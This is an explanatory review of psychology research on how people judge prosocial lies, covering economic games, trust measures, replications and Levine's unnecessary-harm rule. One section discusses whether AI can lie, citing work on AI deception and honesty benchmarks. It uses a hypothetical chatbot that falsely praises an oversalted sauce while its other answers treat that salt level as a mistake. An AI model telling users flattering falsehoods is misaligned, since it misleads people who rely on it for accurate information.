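# How people judge prosocial lies told by humans and by machines

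## What a prosocial lie is and how judgments of it are measured

A prosocial lie is a false statement meant to mislead someone for that person's own good. People tell such lies about gifts and haircuts, and doctors sometimes tell them about a prognosis. Moral philosophers have often condemned all lying. Augustine thought every lie a sin, and Kant held that a liar annihilates his own dignity. Psychologists long studied mainly the lies that people tell for their own gain. Since the mid-2010s, experiments have examined prosocial lies and how people judge those who tell them. Newer studies examine similar lies told by robots and chatbots.

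A dinner host asks a guest whether the meal was good. The guest found the lamb dry and the sauce close to inedible, but she says it was delicious. She wants him to believe her and be pleased.

A chatbot can't taste the meal, so in its version of the case the host types in the recipe as he cooked it, including four tablespoons of salt in a sauce for six, and asks whether it was a good meal. The chatbot replies that it sounds delicious, but when anyone else asks how much salt such a sauce can take, it gives a much smaller figure. The host has now received nearly the same false praise from two sources, and it has pleased him both times. Experiments can test whether he would hold it against both sources equally once he found out.

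### Kinds of lie

*Are liars ethical?* (Levine and Schweitzer, 2014) defines a lie as a false statement intended to mislead someone. Philosophers usually focus on what the speaker believes. Under the traditional definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), a person lies by making a statement to someone else that she believes to be false, intending the other person to believe it. A lie can therefore turn out to be true. In Sartre's story *The Wall*, a prisoner lies to his interrogators by telling them his comrade is hiding in a cemetery. He thinks the comrade is elsewhere, but the comrade happens to be there. Experimenters mostly avoid this complication by using statements that the speaker knows to be false.

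The traditional definition of lying excludes keeping quiet about the lamb and making a true remark chosen to mislead, such as "You must have been cooking all day." It also excludes polite untruths that the speaker doesn't expect to be believed. The encyclopedia's example is a servant who tells an unwelcome visitor that Madam is not at home, expecting him to understand that she does not want to see him. Similarly, if host and guest both take "delicious" as the thing guests say, she deceives nobody, but her answer is a lie if she means him to believe it.

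If a guest tells her host that his dry lamb was delicious, and means the lie to benefit him, she has told a prosocial lie. If the praise earns her a second helping that she then has to eat, it is an altruistic lie, which is a prosocial lie that leaves the liar worse off. Some philosophers instead use "altruistic lie" for an untruth told to a listener who distrusts the speaker, so that he ends up believing what the speaker thinks is true. If the guest's praise benefits her too, by sparing her an awkward conversation, it is what Levine and Schweitzer (2015), in *Prosocial lies*, call a mutually beneficial lie. The opposite of an altruistic lie is a selfish truth, an honest statement that benefits the speaker and harms the listener, such as when a guest says the lamb was dry because she hopes not to be invited again.

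A prosocial lie is meant to help someone other than the liar, while a white lie is a lie about something trivial. People often use the terms interchangeably, but a lie can be one without being the other. A guest who claims to have an early meeting so that she can go home is telling a white lie, but it isn't prosocial because she tells it for her own convenience. A doctor who tells a dying patient that the outlook is better than it is, to comfort him in his last weeks, is telling a prosocial lie about a serious matter.

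The doctor's case also shows how much a prosocial lie can depend on guesswork. The patient may want comfort, or he may want to know how long he has so that he can put his affairs in order. In *Paternalistic lies*, Lupoli, Levine and Greenberg (2018) call a lie paternalistic when its benefit depends on the liar's assumption about what is good for the other person. Stokke, in *Paternalistic Lying and Deception*, gives the example of police officers who tell a widow that her husband died instantly in a car crash, although they know that his death was slow and painful. The liar doesn't have to guess if the lie simply brings the listener money, or if the listener has already asked to be spared the truth. Chicago Booth's *When lying helps, and when it hurts* sets these two cases apart.

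In Chicago Booth's interview *A 'Good' Lie Can Increase Trust*, Levine calls false praise for a bad talk paternalistic, and not prosocial, if the speaker could use the criticism to give a better talk next time. If the speaker could do nothing with the criticism, she counts the praise as a benefit. Her use of "prosocial" is stricter than the 2014 definition, which depends only on what the liar intends. Under that definition, a paternalistic lie is still prosocial because the liar means well, though they may be wrong about what would help. The dinner guest's lie is an example, because a host who plans to cook the lamb again next month could use the truth.

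### Care against honesty

People who hear about a prosocial lie get conflicting evidence about the liar. The guest cares how the host feels, but she is also willing to tell him something false. Levine and Schweitzer describe this as a conflict between two moral principles: care, the obligation to help and protect other people, and justice, which they define as respect for general rules such as "do not lie". They guessed that people would give care more weight, since they thought people value rules like honesty largely because those rules prevent harm.

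Honesty can also be a way of caring, which makes the conflict between the two less clear-cut. Lupoli, Jampol and Oveis (2017), in *Lying Because We Care*, treat both lying and telling the truth as prosocial, because a lie may prevent harm to someone and the truth may do that same person good. Someone who condemns the guest for lying might therefore be defending a rule or might think she let the host down.

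Older research on lying revealed little about how people judge prosocial lies, because nearly all the lies it studied were selfish. Participants judged tax cheats, people who inflated their own test scores, and negotiators who exploited a counterpart. If they disliked these liars, they might have been reacting mostly to the selfishness rather than the lie. One remedy is to compare an altruistic lie with a selfish truth, so that the kinder speaker is the dishonest one. But the two speakers then differ in both honesty and motive, so a preference for the liar does not show that people like the lying. To isolate the effect of the lie, an experimenter also needs an altruistic truth and a selfish lie, and can then compare a liar with a truth-teller who has the same motive.

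### What participants are asked

"How do people judge prosocial liars?" turns out to be at least six questions.

| Quantity | The question behind it | A typical measure |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of the act | Was it right to say this? | Rating whether the speaker "made the morally right decision" |
| Moral character | Is the speaker a good person? | Rating the speaker as "a morally good person" |
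| Benevolence or warmth | Does the speaker mean well? | Agreeing that "This person is kind" |
| Perceived honesty | Does the speaker tell the truth? | Agreeing that "This person tells the truth" |
| Benevolence-based trust | Would I put myself in this person's hands? | Handing over money that the other person is free to keep |
| Integrity-based trust | Would I take this person's word? | Acting on a claim without paying to check it |

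People can judge an act differently from the character of the person who did it. The host's sister might think that the guest did the wrong thing at dinner and still consider her a good person. Some published scales combine the two judgments. The moral-character score in Levine and Schweitzer averages ratings of the person with ratings of the decision, so a higher score could mean that participants admired the speaker, endorsed the choice, or both.

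Benevolence and warmth are close to the same thing, but studies measure them with different questions. *When Honesty Meets Modesty* (Ma, Chen and Yik, 2026) follows a common scheme in social psychology that sorts impressions of people into warmth, meaning their apparent intentions towards others, and competence, their apparent ability to carry those intentions out. One of the four words in its warmth measure is "sincere", and a person could easily deny a known liar that word while still finding him friendly. The benevolence questions in Levine and Schweitzer do not mention truthfulness, but participants answered them much as they answered the questions about moral character. A factor analysis, a technique for finding which answers vary together, put the two sets of questions in one group. The paper reports them separately on theoretical grounds, so a small gap between the benevolence and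 moral character scores is weak evidence that participants judged the two differently.

Trust is a different sort of measure, since it concerns what the judge will risk next. Levine and Schweitzer adopt a standard definition of trust as the intention to accept vulnerability because one expects good things of another person. They then separate two reasons for expecting them. Benevolence-based trust rests on the other person's kindness, and people draw on it when they lend money or confide a secret. Integrity-based trust rests on the other person's truthfulness. An employer relies on it when she accepts a candidate's account of his last job without calling the firm, and so does anyone who acts on advice. (Ability is a third usual ground for trust, but prosocial lies bear on it less directly.)

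A prosocial lie can raise trust in the liar's benevolence while lowering trust in her integrity. Suppose a guest praises her host's lamb, and he learns a week later that she disliked it. He may think she was kind and be happier than before to leave his children with her for an afternoon, but he may also stop asking her about his cooking because her praise no longer tells him anything. *Trust promotes unethical behavior* (Yip and Schweitzer, 2015) makes the same point about falsely telling a colleague that his research is interesting, which can signal both high benevolence and low integrity. A finding that a lie "increased trust" or "damaged trust" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which kind of trust the researchers measured. The distinction also matters for chatbots, because a host who asks one about a recipe wants information, and his trust in the answer is mostly integrity-based.

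### Four ways to study the judgment

Economic games, such as the Number Game and the trust games, use real money and simple rules. The payoffs determine who gains and who loses from a lie, so the experimenter can vary the speaker's apparent motive while keeping the false statement the same. Random assignment then supports claims about cause. Participants also have to act on their opinions and can lose money if they are wrong. But the situations are sparse, with lies about coin flips or random numbers, sums of a dollar or two, and players who are strangers. Motives are far plainer than they are at a dinner table, where a guest's kindness and her wish to avoid a scene are hard to tell apart. The choices also don't measure trust alone. Levine and Schweitzer acknowledge that people may also hand over money because they like equal shares or don't mind risk.

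In a scenario study, participants read a short invented story and rate what a character did. Stories can involve events that no experimenter could stage, such as deaths and diagnoses, and researchers can change a single detail. Chicago Booth's *Why We Should Teach People How to Lie* describes a story in which someone falsely praises a colleague's presentation. The versions differ in whether the colleague had said she preferred comfort to candor. Researchers can use the same method to test for an agent effect, a difference in judgment caused only by whether the story calls the speaker a human or a machine. They can't use it to learn how people behave when the lie is about them. Readers know from the start that the statement is false, and their own feelings aren't at stake. Some studies partly address this limitation by adding hypothetical choices to the ratings. Ma and colleagues, who study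 lies about test results, ask participants which of two characters they would share a secret with and whose name for an unfamiliar object they would adopt.

Field studies collect lies from ordinary life through methods such as diaries or records of real conversations. They can show how often people tell prosocial lies, to whom and about what, in relationships that have a past and a future. It is hard to separate causes in these studies, because a person who lies kindly to her friends probably differs from a blunt person in many other ways. Deceived people also can't judge a lie they don't know about, so their recorded reactions come from lies that failed or that somebody confessed.

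The remaining design puts the participant in a live interaction with a person, a robot or a chatbot that says something false. Researchers can then observe what participants do when they discover the lie, including whether they continue the conversation or follow the next piece of advice. Ethics rules keep the lies mild, and the sessions are usually short. With robots, a voice, a face or a clumsy movement may affect the reaction as much as the lie does, and a result from one robot may not apply to a text chatbot. This design can't measure slow effects either, unless researchers bring people back repeatedly. Levine and Schweitzer suspected that such effects exist, and that people may value a habitual prosocial liar's kindness less over time as she loses credibility.

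### Whether a machine can lie

The discussion so far assumes a speaker with beliefs and intentions. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) observe that lying, as philosophers understand it, requires beliefs, intentions and the ability to make assertions, and that whether even the most advanced AI models have any of the three is highly controversial. If the chatbot has no beliefs about salt, its false praise of the sauce may do harm, but it isn't a lie in the traditional sense.

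One response is to define deception by its effects. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) calls an algorithm deceptive if its operation leads someone to accept a falsehood as true while the algorithm does not itself operate as though the falsehood were true. To "accept" a claim here means only to act as if it were true. The chatbot is deceptive under this definition if the host makes the sauce again and the chatbot's other answers treat that much salt as a mistake. The definition is broader than lying because it includes omissions and misleading truths.

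Another response keeps the traditional definition and looks for a stand-in for belief. In *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of honesty in AI models, researchers ask a model a neutral question three times and then ask two more about related details. If the answers all agree, they credit the model with a belief, which its later statements can contradict. Otherwise, they don't count the model as having lied. Identifying beliefs this way is difficult because, as *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) explains, a change of context easily changes what a language model appears to believe, and models readily treat a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. A model that praises the sauce might be contradicting a belief about salt, or it might be playing a gracious friend, and a speaker who says something false while playing a role isn't ordinarily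 lying.

Participants in experiments can react without settling this dispute, and researchers can simply ask them whether they would say that a robot lied. But the dispute still affects how their ratings can be interpreted. Participants who disagree that a human guest "has good intentions" are criticizing her, but those who give a chatbot the same low rating may suspect it of bad intentions or may think it has no intentions at all, and researchers can't tell which from the rating alone.

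## Economic games with human liars

Much of the evidence that people can think well of a liar comes from a game played for money. One player, the sender, privately learns a fact, such as which number a computer has drawn. She reports it, truthfully or not, to the receiver, who has no other information about the number and tries to guess it. His guess determines what both players earn, and only the sender knows the amounts. Gneezy introduced this kind of game in 2005, and Erat and Gneezy used it in 2012 to study lies that help the receiver.

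### The Number Game

In the Number Game, which Levine and Schweitzer built for their 2014 experiments, a computer picks a number from 1 to 5. In the experiments it always picked 4. If the receiver also chooses 4, the sender earns $2 and the receiver gets nothing. If the receiver chooses any other number, the sender earns $1.75 and the receiver earns $1. The sender knows that most receivers choose the number in the sender's message. A sender who truthfully reports 4 will therefore probably earn $2 and leave the receiver with nothing. If the sender reports 2 instead, the receiver will probably choose 2 and earn $1, and the lie will cost the sender 25 cents.

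Each participant learned what one earlier sender had done in this game and rated that sender on seven-point scales, without playing the game themselves. In Study 1, 196 people with an average age of 20 rated either a sender who had told the altruistic lie or one who had told the selfish truth. Participants noticed the lie, since they rated the liar much lower on honesty (3.50 against 5.06), but they still rated her higher on moral character (5.03 against 4.30) and benevolence (5.36 against 3.98).

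That comparison can't show that anyone approved of the lying, because the liar was also the generous one. Study 2 separated lying from generosity. Some of its 211 participants saw the original payoffs, and the others saw them reversed, so that telling the truth was generous and lying was selfish. Senders also knew that the computer would replace their message with the opposite one a quarter of the time. A sender could lie to help the receiver and still leave them with nothing, because the computer had delivered the truth.

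Honest senders averaged 4.98 on moral character and liars 3.97, while senders with a generous motive averaged 5.21 and selfish ones 3.71. Lying therefore lowered a sender's rating by about one point and selfishness by about one and a half, and the two effects roughly added up. Because selfishness lowered ratings more, the generous liar still scored higher than the selfish truth-teller, 4.80 to 4.31. This gap was smaller than in Study 1 and only just statistically significant (p = 0.043, meaning chance alone would produce a gap this large about 4% of the time). Participants preferred the liar only when the honest sender was selfish. On benevolence, the sender who was both generous and honest scored 5.64, above the generous liar's 4.97, a difference that was hidden in Study 1.

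A kind motive also made the liar seem less dishonest. Participants rated the generous liar 3.91 for honesty and the selfish liar 2.42, although both had sent the same kind of false message.

No rating differed detectably between lies that worked and lies that failed, though with roughly 105 people in each group, the study could have missed a small effect. A computer also caused the failures at random, whereas most kind lies fail because the liar misjudged what would help. Participants might be less forgiving of that kind of mistake.

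In Study 3, Levine and Schweitzer varied the cost to the liar and the benefit to the receiver separately. Telling the truth always paid the sender $2 and the receiver nothing. Each of the 269 online participants saw a sender who either told one of four kinds of lie or turned down the chance to tell it.

| What the lie did | Sender and receiver earn if she lies | Moral character of the liar | Moral character of the truth-teller |
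|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing for anyone | $2.00 and $0 | 3.58 | 4.52 |
| Cost the liar, helped nobody | $1.75 and $0 | 3.68 | 4.75 |
| Helped the receiver at no cost | $2.00 and $1 | 5.03 | 3.87 |
| Helped the receiver, cost the liar | $1.75 and $1 | 4.75 | 3.93 |

Participants rated the liar below the scale's midpoint of 4 when her lie helped nobody, so they did object to lying even when it harmed no one. Part of that low score may reflect suspicion about the motives of someone who lies for no reason. When the lie earned the receiver a dollar, the ranking reversed. Participants rated the helpful lie about as highly whether or not the liar sacrificed anything to tell it.

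In the last column, truth-tellers scored about 4.5 when the alternative was a pointless lie and about 3.9 when it was a helpful one, even though they all did the same thing, with the same payoffs. Participants apparently judged a sender more harshly for telling the truth when she could have helped by lying. The effect was modest, and for the costless lie it fell just short of significance.

### Handing money to a liar

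People can give a prosocial liar a high rating without risking anything. Levine and Schweitzer (2015) used the trust game, a standard tool in economics and psychology, to test whether people would also risk money on one.

The participant starts with $1. If she keeps it, her partner gets nothing. If she passes it to him, it triples to $3, and he can either keep all of it or return $1.50 to her. If he keeps everything, she ends with nothing and has no recourse. A player who cares only about her expected earnings should pass the dollar only if she thinks the chance of a return is better than two in three. Her partner makes no claim that she could believe or doubt, so her decision depends mainly on whether she expects him to treat her decently. Passing the money is therefore a measure of benevolence-based trust.

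Before this game, participants learned how their partner had behaved as a sender in a game like the Number Game, usually with a coin flip instead of a number. The table shows the share of participants who then passed their money (or, in Study 2, lottery tickets) to a partner who had told a helpful lie, and to one who had told a truth that left the receiver worse off.

| Study and participants | The partner's lie | Passed after the lie | Passed after the truth |
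|---|---|---|---|
| 1a (121) | Altruistic, told to the participant | 56% | 32% |
| 1b (257) | Altruistic, told to someone else | 39% | 21% |
| 2 (293) | Helpful and costless to the liar | 69% | 37% |
| 2 (same study) | Helpful to both | 59% | 36% |
| 3a (312) | Altruistic, told to someone else | 48% | 26% |
| 3b (974) | Altruistic, told to someone else | 71% | 28% |
| 4 (262 in this game) | Four helpful lies to four people | 57% | 40% |

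Stakes and samples differed between studies, so results are best compared within a row. Each row after the first rules out an alternative explanation for the liar's advantage. In Study 1a, the partner's lie was meant to earn the participant a dollar, so the participant might have passed money out of gratitude. In Study 1b, the lie had been told to someone else, and participants still trusted the liar more. Participants might also have wanted to compensate an altruistic liar for the loss, but in Study 2 the liar lost nothing or gained 25 cents. The advantage was somewhat smaller when the liar gained, but not significantly.

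Studies 3a and 3b repeated the crossed design of the Number Game, with generous and selfish versions of both lies and truths. In Study 3a, 48% of participants passed their money to a generous liar and 47% to a generous truth-teller, compared with 24% to a selfish liar and 26% to a selfish truth-teller. Levine and Schweitzer concluded that selfishness harms trust but deception does not. On the rating scales, however, participants reported trusting liars less than truth-tellers (3.05 against 3.46). In the larger Study 3b, lying lowered trust ratings only for selfish partners, and the generous liar and generous truth-teller were rated almost the same (4.68 and 4.71).

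Study 3b also included partners whose choice the participants never learned, which gives a baseline that the other studies lack. When participants knew only that the partner could choose between an altruistic lie and a selfish truth, 44% passed their money. The figure rose to 71% if they learned that he had lied and fell to 28% if they learned that he had told the truth. Credit given to the liar therefore accounted for 27 points of the 43-point gap, and blame given to the truth-teller accounted for the other 16, which would also be attributed to the lie without the baseline.

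### The Rely-or-Verify game

Levine and Schweitzer designed a second game to test whether people would believe a prosocial liar, since the findings above don't show this. The participant, called the Blue player, has to report whether the amount of money in a jar of coins is odd or even. A correct report earns her $1.50 and a wrong one earns nothing. The Red player, who knows the amount, sends her a message in which he or she reports it as odd or even. The Blue player can rely on the message or pay 50 cents to learn the right answer.

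| | Blue relies | Blue verifies |
|---|---|---|
| Red's message is true | Blue $1.50, Red $0.75 | Blue $1.00, Red $0.50 |
| Red's message is false | Blue $0, Red $1.50 | Blue $1.00, Red $0 |

Suppose the jar holds an even amount and Red says it is odd. If Blue relies on him, she reports "odd" and earns nothing, while he earns $1.50, twice what he would have earned by telling the truth. If she verifies, she gets $1 and he gets nothing. Verifying guarantees her a dollar, so relying has a higher expected payoff only if she thinks Red is more than two-thirds likely to be truthful. She has some reason to doubt that, because Red earns more on average by lying whenever Blue players rely on his messages more than 40% of the time.

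In Study 4, participants first learned how a partner had behaved as a sender in four rounds of the coin-flip game, each with a different receiver. The partner had either told the truth every time or lied every time, and each lie raised the receiver's payoff from 25 cents to a dollar. Lying cost the sender money in two of the rounds and earned the sender more in the other two, so the honest partner had twice told a truth that left both players with less money than a lie would have. The sender's payoffs across the four rounds add up to $5.75 for either partner, so neither lying nor honesty was more profitable overall.

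Participants then played one of the two games with this partner. The four lies made people more willing to pass their money to the partner in the trust game (57% did so with the liar and 40% with the truth-teller), but less willing to rely on the partner's message in Rely-or-Verify (37% with the liar and 57% with the truth-teller).

This caution is slightly surprising, because the partner had only told lies that helped the listener. In Rely-or-Verify, a false message would hurt the listener, so a participant who interpreted the partner's past lies charitably could have expected the truth. Most participants either did not draw that distinction or did not want to risk a sure dollar to gain 50 cents more.

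Levine and Schweitzer describe the result as harm to integrity-based trust, but Study 4 had no partner with an unknown record, so it can't show whether the liar lost trust or the truth-teller gained it. In their pilot study, 31% of participants relied on a partner about whom they knew nothing, slightly fewer than the 37% who relied on the prosocial liar in Study 4. These figures suggest that the liar lost no trust and that people were responding to seeing somebody tell the truth at her own expense. The comparison is loose, though, because the pilot used a different group of people, recruited in person rather than online.

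Rely-or-Verify is also an imperfect measure of integrity. In the pilot, the decision to rely on a partner correlated almost as strongly with ratings of the partner's benevolence (0.48) as with ratings of integrity (0.52). This makes sense, since a kind Red player wouldn't want to cost Blue her $1.50. But it means the games separate the two kinds of trust less cleanly than the theory does. If anything, the liar's reputation for kindness should have helped her there, and she still did worse than the truth-teller.

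### Whether altruistic liars really are kinder

People who hand money to a prosocial liar are trusting that the liar is kind. Levine and Schweitzer's trust-game studies don't show whether that trust was justified, because they did not compare what liars and truth-tellers did with the money passed to them. *Does telling white lies signal pro-social preferences?* (Biziou-van-Pol, Haenen and colleagues, 2015) instead measured the generosity of people who had just chosen whether to lie.

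The 1,212 American participants were each told whether they belonged to group 1 or group 2 and then had to declare their group. The other player made no decisions, so participants didn't have to guess whether a lie would be believed. Telling the truth paid both players 10 cents. For half the participants, lying was altruistic, paying the liar 9 cents and the other player 30. For the rest, lying paid both players 15 cents. Economists call this kind of mutually beneficial lie a Pareto white lie. Afterwards each participant played one of two games. In the dictator game, a player divides 20 cents between herself and a stranger however she likes. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each decide whether to give up 10 cents so that the other receives 20.

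Only 23% of participants told the altruistic lie, although it cost them just one cent and gave the other player 20 more. Their odds of cooperating afterwards in the prisoner's dilemma were about three and a half times those of the truth-tellers. They also gave more in the dictator game, but that difference was borderline (p = 0.063, or 0.03 after adjusting for age, sex and education). The pattern reversed for the mutually beneficial lie, which 83% told. Truth-tellers then cooperated more and also gave more, though the difference in giving was again borderline. Cappelen and colleagues had already found in 2013 that people who told mutually beneficial lies gave less in the dictator game.

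Biziou-van-Pol and colleagues suggest that when a lie costs the liar money, some people tell the truth on principle, but many do so just to keep the cent. When a lie pays everybody, selfish people have no reason to refuse it, so the few who still tell the truth are mostly people with strong principles, who also tend to share and cooperate. This explanation came after the results, but it fits the findings for both kinds of lie. It also fits the base rates. Three-quarters of people refuse to tell the costly lie, while five in six tell the one that pays everybody, so telling the costly lie is much more informative about a person.

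So the participants who trusted altruistic liars were probably right to. Those who gave extra trust to the mutually beneficial liars in the 2015 trust game had weaker grounds. Honest senders in that study may well have been less kind than average, though, because telling the truth gave them $2 and left a stranger with nothing, whereas in the other experiment it gave both players 10 cents. Many ordinary polite lies also benefit the speaker, so they too may be poor evidence of a kind character.

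A second line of work starts with personality. *Dishonesty as a signal of trustworthiness* (Ścigała, Schild and Zettler, 2020) studied Honesty-Humility, a trait that covers fairness and sincerity. *Cheating to benefit others* (2023) points out that the trait includes both honesty and concern for other people, so when kindness requires a lie, someone who scores high on it has reasons both to lie and to tell the truth.

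In Ścigała and colleagues' lying-trust game, another player has £10 and passes either £1 or all of it to the participant, and the amount passed triples. The participant then rolls a die in private, and the number she reports determines how the money is divided. A six gives her everything, a one gives the other player everything, and a three or four splits it nearly evenly. If the other player passed the full £10 and she rolls a six, an honest report earns her £30 and leaves him with nothing. If she reports a four instead, she keeps £18 and he gets £12. The researchers call this trustworthy dishonesty, a lie told in order to deserve someone's trust.

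Only the participant sees the roll, so the researchers have to infer lying from the totals. An honest group should report a six about one time in six. If it reports fewer, some people who rolled a six must have hidden it. In the first study, when the other player had passed everything, the tenth of participants with the highest Honesty-Humility scores reported so few sixes that an estimated 57% of those who rolled one had lied about it. When the other player had passed only £1, the estimate was 10%, which was indistinguishable from zero.

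The 57% estimate has a margin of error from 22% to 86%, because the top tenth was only about 85 people, of whom about 14 should have rolled a six. A second study, with 2,230 people on a different recruitment platform, found no sign that high scorers hid sixes. They seemed to hide ones and twos, which is lying for their own benefit. A third, with 3,137 people on the original platform, estimated the share of hidden sixes at 28% for high scorers and 5% for low scorers, but the high scorers also appeared to hide twos. Ścigała and colleagues acknowledge that most of these analyses departed from their preregistered plans, and that they chose the 10% cut-off after looking at the data. They also note that people may have been evening out the payoffs rather than repaying trust. I put little weight on the exact percentages.

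Still, the two studies on the original platform suggest that some people who tell generous lies otherwise care a good deal about honesty.

### Money, strangers and known motives

The games are clearer than ordinary prosocial lies, partly because the benefit is money, so the sender, unlike someone telling a paternalistic lie, doesn't have to guess what would be good for the receiver. Levine and Schweitzer thought that lies told to protect feelings might earn even more trust than lies about money, because they seem more innocent and make people feel secure. But they also cite work by Wang and Murnighan in which people saw lying to a patient about a medication as less benevolent than honesty, and trusted the liar less. The favorable judgments in the games may therefore extend only to lies whose benefit is just as clear. That would fit Levine's argument in *Community standards of deception* that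 people accept deception when it prevents unnecessary harm.

The players are also strangers who never meet again. Even the habitual liar in Study 4 had lied to four different people, once each, so no receiver could learn that her messages were worthless. Single-session games like these can't test Levine and Schweitzer's suggestion that prosocial lies may help most early in a relationship, when people want emotional security, and that honesty may later become the better sign of closeness.

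The most serious objection is that participants could work out almost exactly why the sender lied, because they saw the payoffs and knew that she had seen them too. Outside the laboratory people seldom can, and Levine and Schweitzer acknowledge that people sometimes read selfish motives into kind acts. Their study of mutually beneficial lies addresses this only slightly. The liar in that study also gained, but only 25 cents against the receiver's dollar, and participants knew both figures. Levine and Schweitzer concede that a larger gain might have led people to discount the kindness.

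Uncertainty about motives may also be why people who approve of particular lies still favor honesty as a rule. *Lying is ethical, but honesty is the best policy*, by Jensen, Levine and colleagues, traces the preference for unconditional honesty to a wish to avoid harmful lies. Someone who permits kind lies has to rely on each liar to judge correctly which lies are kind. Participants in the Number Game did not face that risk because the experimenter had already decided which lies were kind.

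Participants in the Number Game seem to have treated false messages as lies, even though the rules allowed them, as poker allows bluffing. They marked down senders who told pointless lies, which they would have had no reason to do if they thought the rules excused any false message. In the coin-flip game, participants also rated altruistic liars as far more deceptive than selfish truth-tellers. Ścigała and colleagues worry that the private die roll in their own task might similarly look like permission to cheat.

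### Replications

Erat and Gneezy's 2012 findings have been only partly replicated. In their study, 43% of senders told an altruistic lie and 76% told a mutually beneficial one. Biziou-van-Pol and colleagues also found that altruistic lies were less common, but their rate was 23%, in a game where the second player was passive and the sums were only cents. Erat and Gneezy reported that women told more altruistic lies and men told more mutually beneficial ones. In the later experiment, men told more altruistic lies (26% against 18%), and there was no difference between men and women for mutually beneficial lies.

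FORRT's *White Lies*, an entry in an online atlas of replication studies, lists one replication of Erat and Gneezy and labels it "statistically successful but flawed". That replication, Vanberg's *Who never tells a lie?* (2017), also reports two new experiments designed to detect a pure aversion to lying, meaning a reluctance to lie whatever the consequences. Vanberg found no evidence of one. His result concerns what senders do, so it doesn't contradict the finding that observers look down on pointless lies. People may well condemn others for a lie they would tell without much discomfort themselves. Vanberg's result is harder to reconcile with the Amsterdam group's experiment, in which 17% of participants told the truth when a lie would have paid both players 5 cents more. Those participants had passed a comprehension test, and no receiver could act on what they said, so some dislike of lying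 seems the simplest explanation.

Independent direct replications of the two sets of experiments on prosocial liars are hard to find. Levine and Schweitzer repeated their own main results. Participants rated the altruistic liar as more moral than the selfish truth-teller in all three studies of 2014, and they passed more money to helpful liars in all six trust-game experiments of 2015. These studies used close variants of one game, with participants recruited in the northeastern United States or through Amazon's online labor market. The finding that prosocial lies lower integrity-based trust comes from only one experiment, in which 195 people played Rely-or-Verify.

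## Scenario studies of when people approve of a human lie

Outside the economic games, most kind lies spare someone's feelings. Their benefit is harder to judge than a sum of money because the truth might have both hurt and helped the listener. Emma Levine, a psychologist at the University of Chicago, studied such lies mainly with short written stories. She concluded that people approve of a lie when the truth would hurt the listener and be of little use to them.

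### Eight kinds of acceptable lie

Levine first surveyed people about when it is acceptable to lie and when they would want someone to lie to them, and sorted the answers into recurring types. She then tested these types in experiments. A 2019 draft of the paper listed nine implicit rules about who the listener is, what the conversation is about and when it takes place. The version published in 2022 has eight, which Levine calls community standards of deception. She describes them as unwritten rules that most people follow and recognize once someone states them.

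The table lists the eight kinds of case. Only the examples of the wedding and the dog come from Levine's research.

| Kind of case | Example | Why the truth can seem unnecessary |
|---|---|---|
| The listener is emotionally fragile | A woman whose father died last week asks if her report was any good | It would hurt less later |
| The listener is near death | A dying man asks if his old firm is doing well | He has no time left to act on it |
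| The truth would confuse the listener | A woman with dementia asks when her late husband will be home | She can't take it in |
| The truth would embarrass the listener in public | A man asks about his singing in front of his guests | It can wait until they have left |
| The truth would distract the listener from something important | An employee asks about layoffs the day before her wedding | It can wait until she is back |
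| The matter is trivial | An aunt asks if her nephew uses the mug she gave him | Nothing depends on it |
| The matter is subjective | A friend asks if his new sofa is handsome | It is only one person's taste |
| The listener can't control the matter | A man asks if his dog suffered before it died | Nothing he does will change it |

One experiment that Chicago Booth describes used a story about a manager who has a list of employees the company will lay off within a month. An employee on the list drops in on a Friday afternoon to ask about the reorganization. Just under 23% of participants said it would be acceptable for the manager to lie. When the story added that the employee was getting married the next day, 52% said so.

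Changing one detail more than doubled approval, which is good evidence that the timing of bad news matters to people. It is weaker evidence of a shared standard, because nearly half of the participants still didn't accept the lie. A manager who followed that standard would take a considerable risk with his reputation.

The wedding case also differs from the dog case. Knowing how the dog died will never be useful to its owner, but the employee needs to know about her job, and the lie only delays the news. In an interview for the Hidden Brain podcast episode *When It's Okay to Lie*, Levine says that hurtful truths in such moments are best saved for later. Participants who accepted the manager's lie may therefore have assumed that he would tell the employee soon after the honeymoon.

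### The unnecessary-harm rule

Levine explains all eight standards by arguing that people accept a lie when it prevents unnecessary harm. She calls harm unnecessary if the truth would cause emotional pain without helping the listener learn, grow or gain anything else of lasting value. Painful feedback that the listener can use causes necessary harm, and people think the speaker should give it even if a lie would spare the listener's feelings.

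Levine tested this explanation with stories that varied how much the truth would hurt and how much good it would do. Participants approved of lying more when they thought the truth would be more harmful or less valuable. People gave the same reasoning when they explained their views in their own words. Levine told Hidden Brain that about 75% of her participants justify deception this way.

Suppose Maya rehearses a conference talk for a colleague on Monday, three days before she gives it. Her slides are muddled, but he tells her the talk is great. The truth would hurt, but she would have time to fix the slides, so the rule forbids the lie. Now suppose he says the same thing on Friday, after she has given the talk, still muddled, and won't give it again. The truth would hurt just as much but could no longer improve the talk, so the rule permits the lie.

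In this pair, the date matters only because it affects whether Maya can use the truth. Her colleague may praise the slides if she asks five minutes before she goes on stage, since she can't change them and criticism would rattle her. If she asks on Friday but is giving the same talk again next month, he should tell her the truth.

In her interview with Chicago Booth, Levine allows false praise only if the listener can do nothing with the criticism. Most people who speak at a conference will speak in public again. So even on Friday, the colleague's lie fits Levine's rule only if he assumes that Maya has nothing to learn from criticism of her slides, and he may be wrong.

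### Whether liars, listeners and onlookers agree

Levine tested whether people's approval of a lie depends on their role by having one group judge it as the speaker, another as the listener and a third as an outsider. According to Chicago Booth, a majority of each group endorsed deception when the truth would do considerable immediate harm and have little long-term value. Levine had already argued in her dissertation, *Navigating the Tension Between Benevolence and Honesty* (2016), that philosophers were wrong to assume that people would rarely consent to being deceived.

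Participants applied the rule to themselves in their own examples. One wanted an honest opinion of an outfit while still at home and able to change, but false reassurance once at a bar, where the truth would only ruin the evening.

A study by Cantarero, described in Nautilus' *When liars are perceived as more moral*, appears to contradict this. Participants were fairly lenient towards evaluators who lied to spare people's feelings, but when they had to choose an evaluator for themselves, 70% picked an honest one. The unnecessary-harm rule can explain much of this, because people usually want an evaluation so that they can do better next time. But it doesn't easily explain why participants were lenient when the evaluator was lying to someone else. Perhaps people overlook the value of criticism more easily when someone else is missing out on it.

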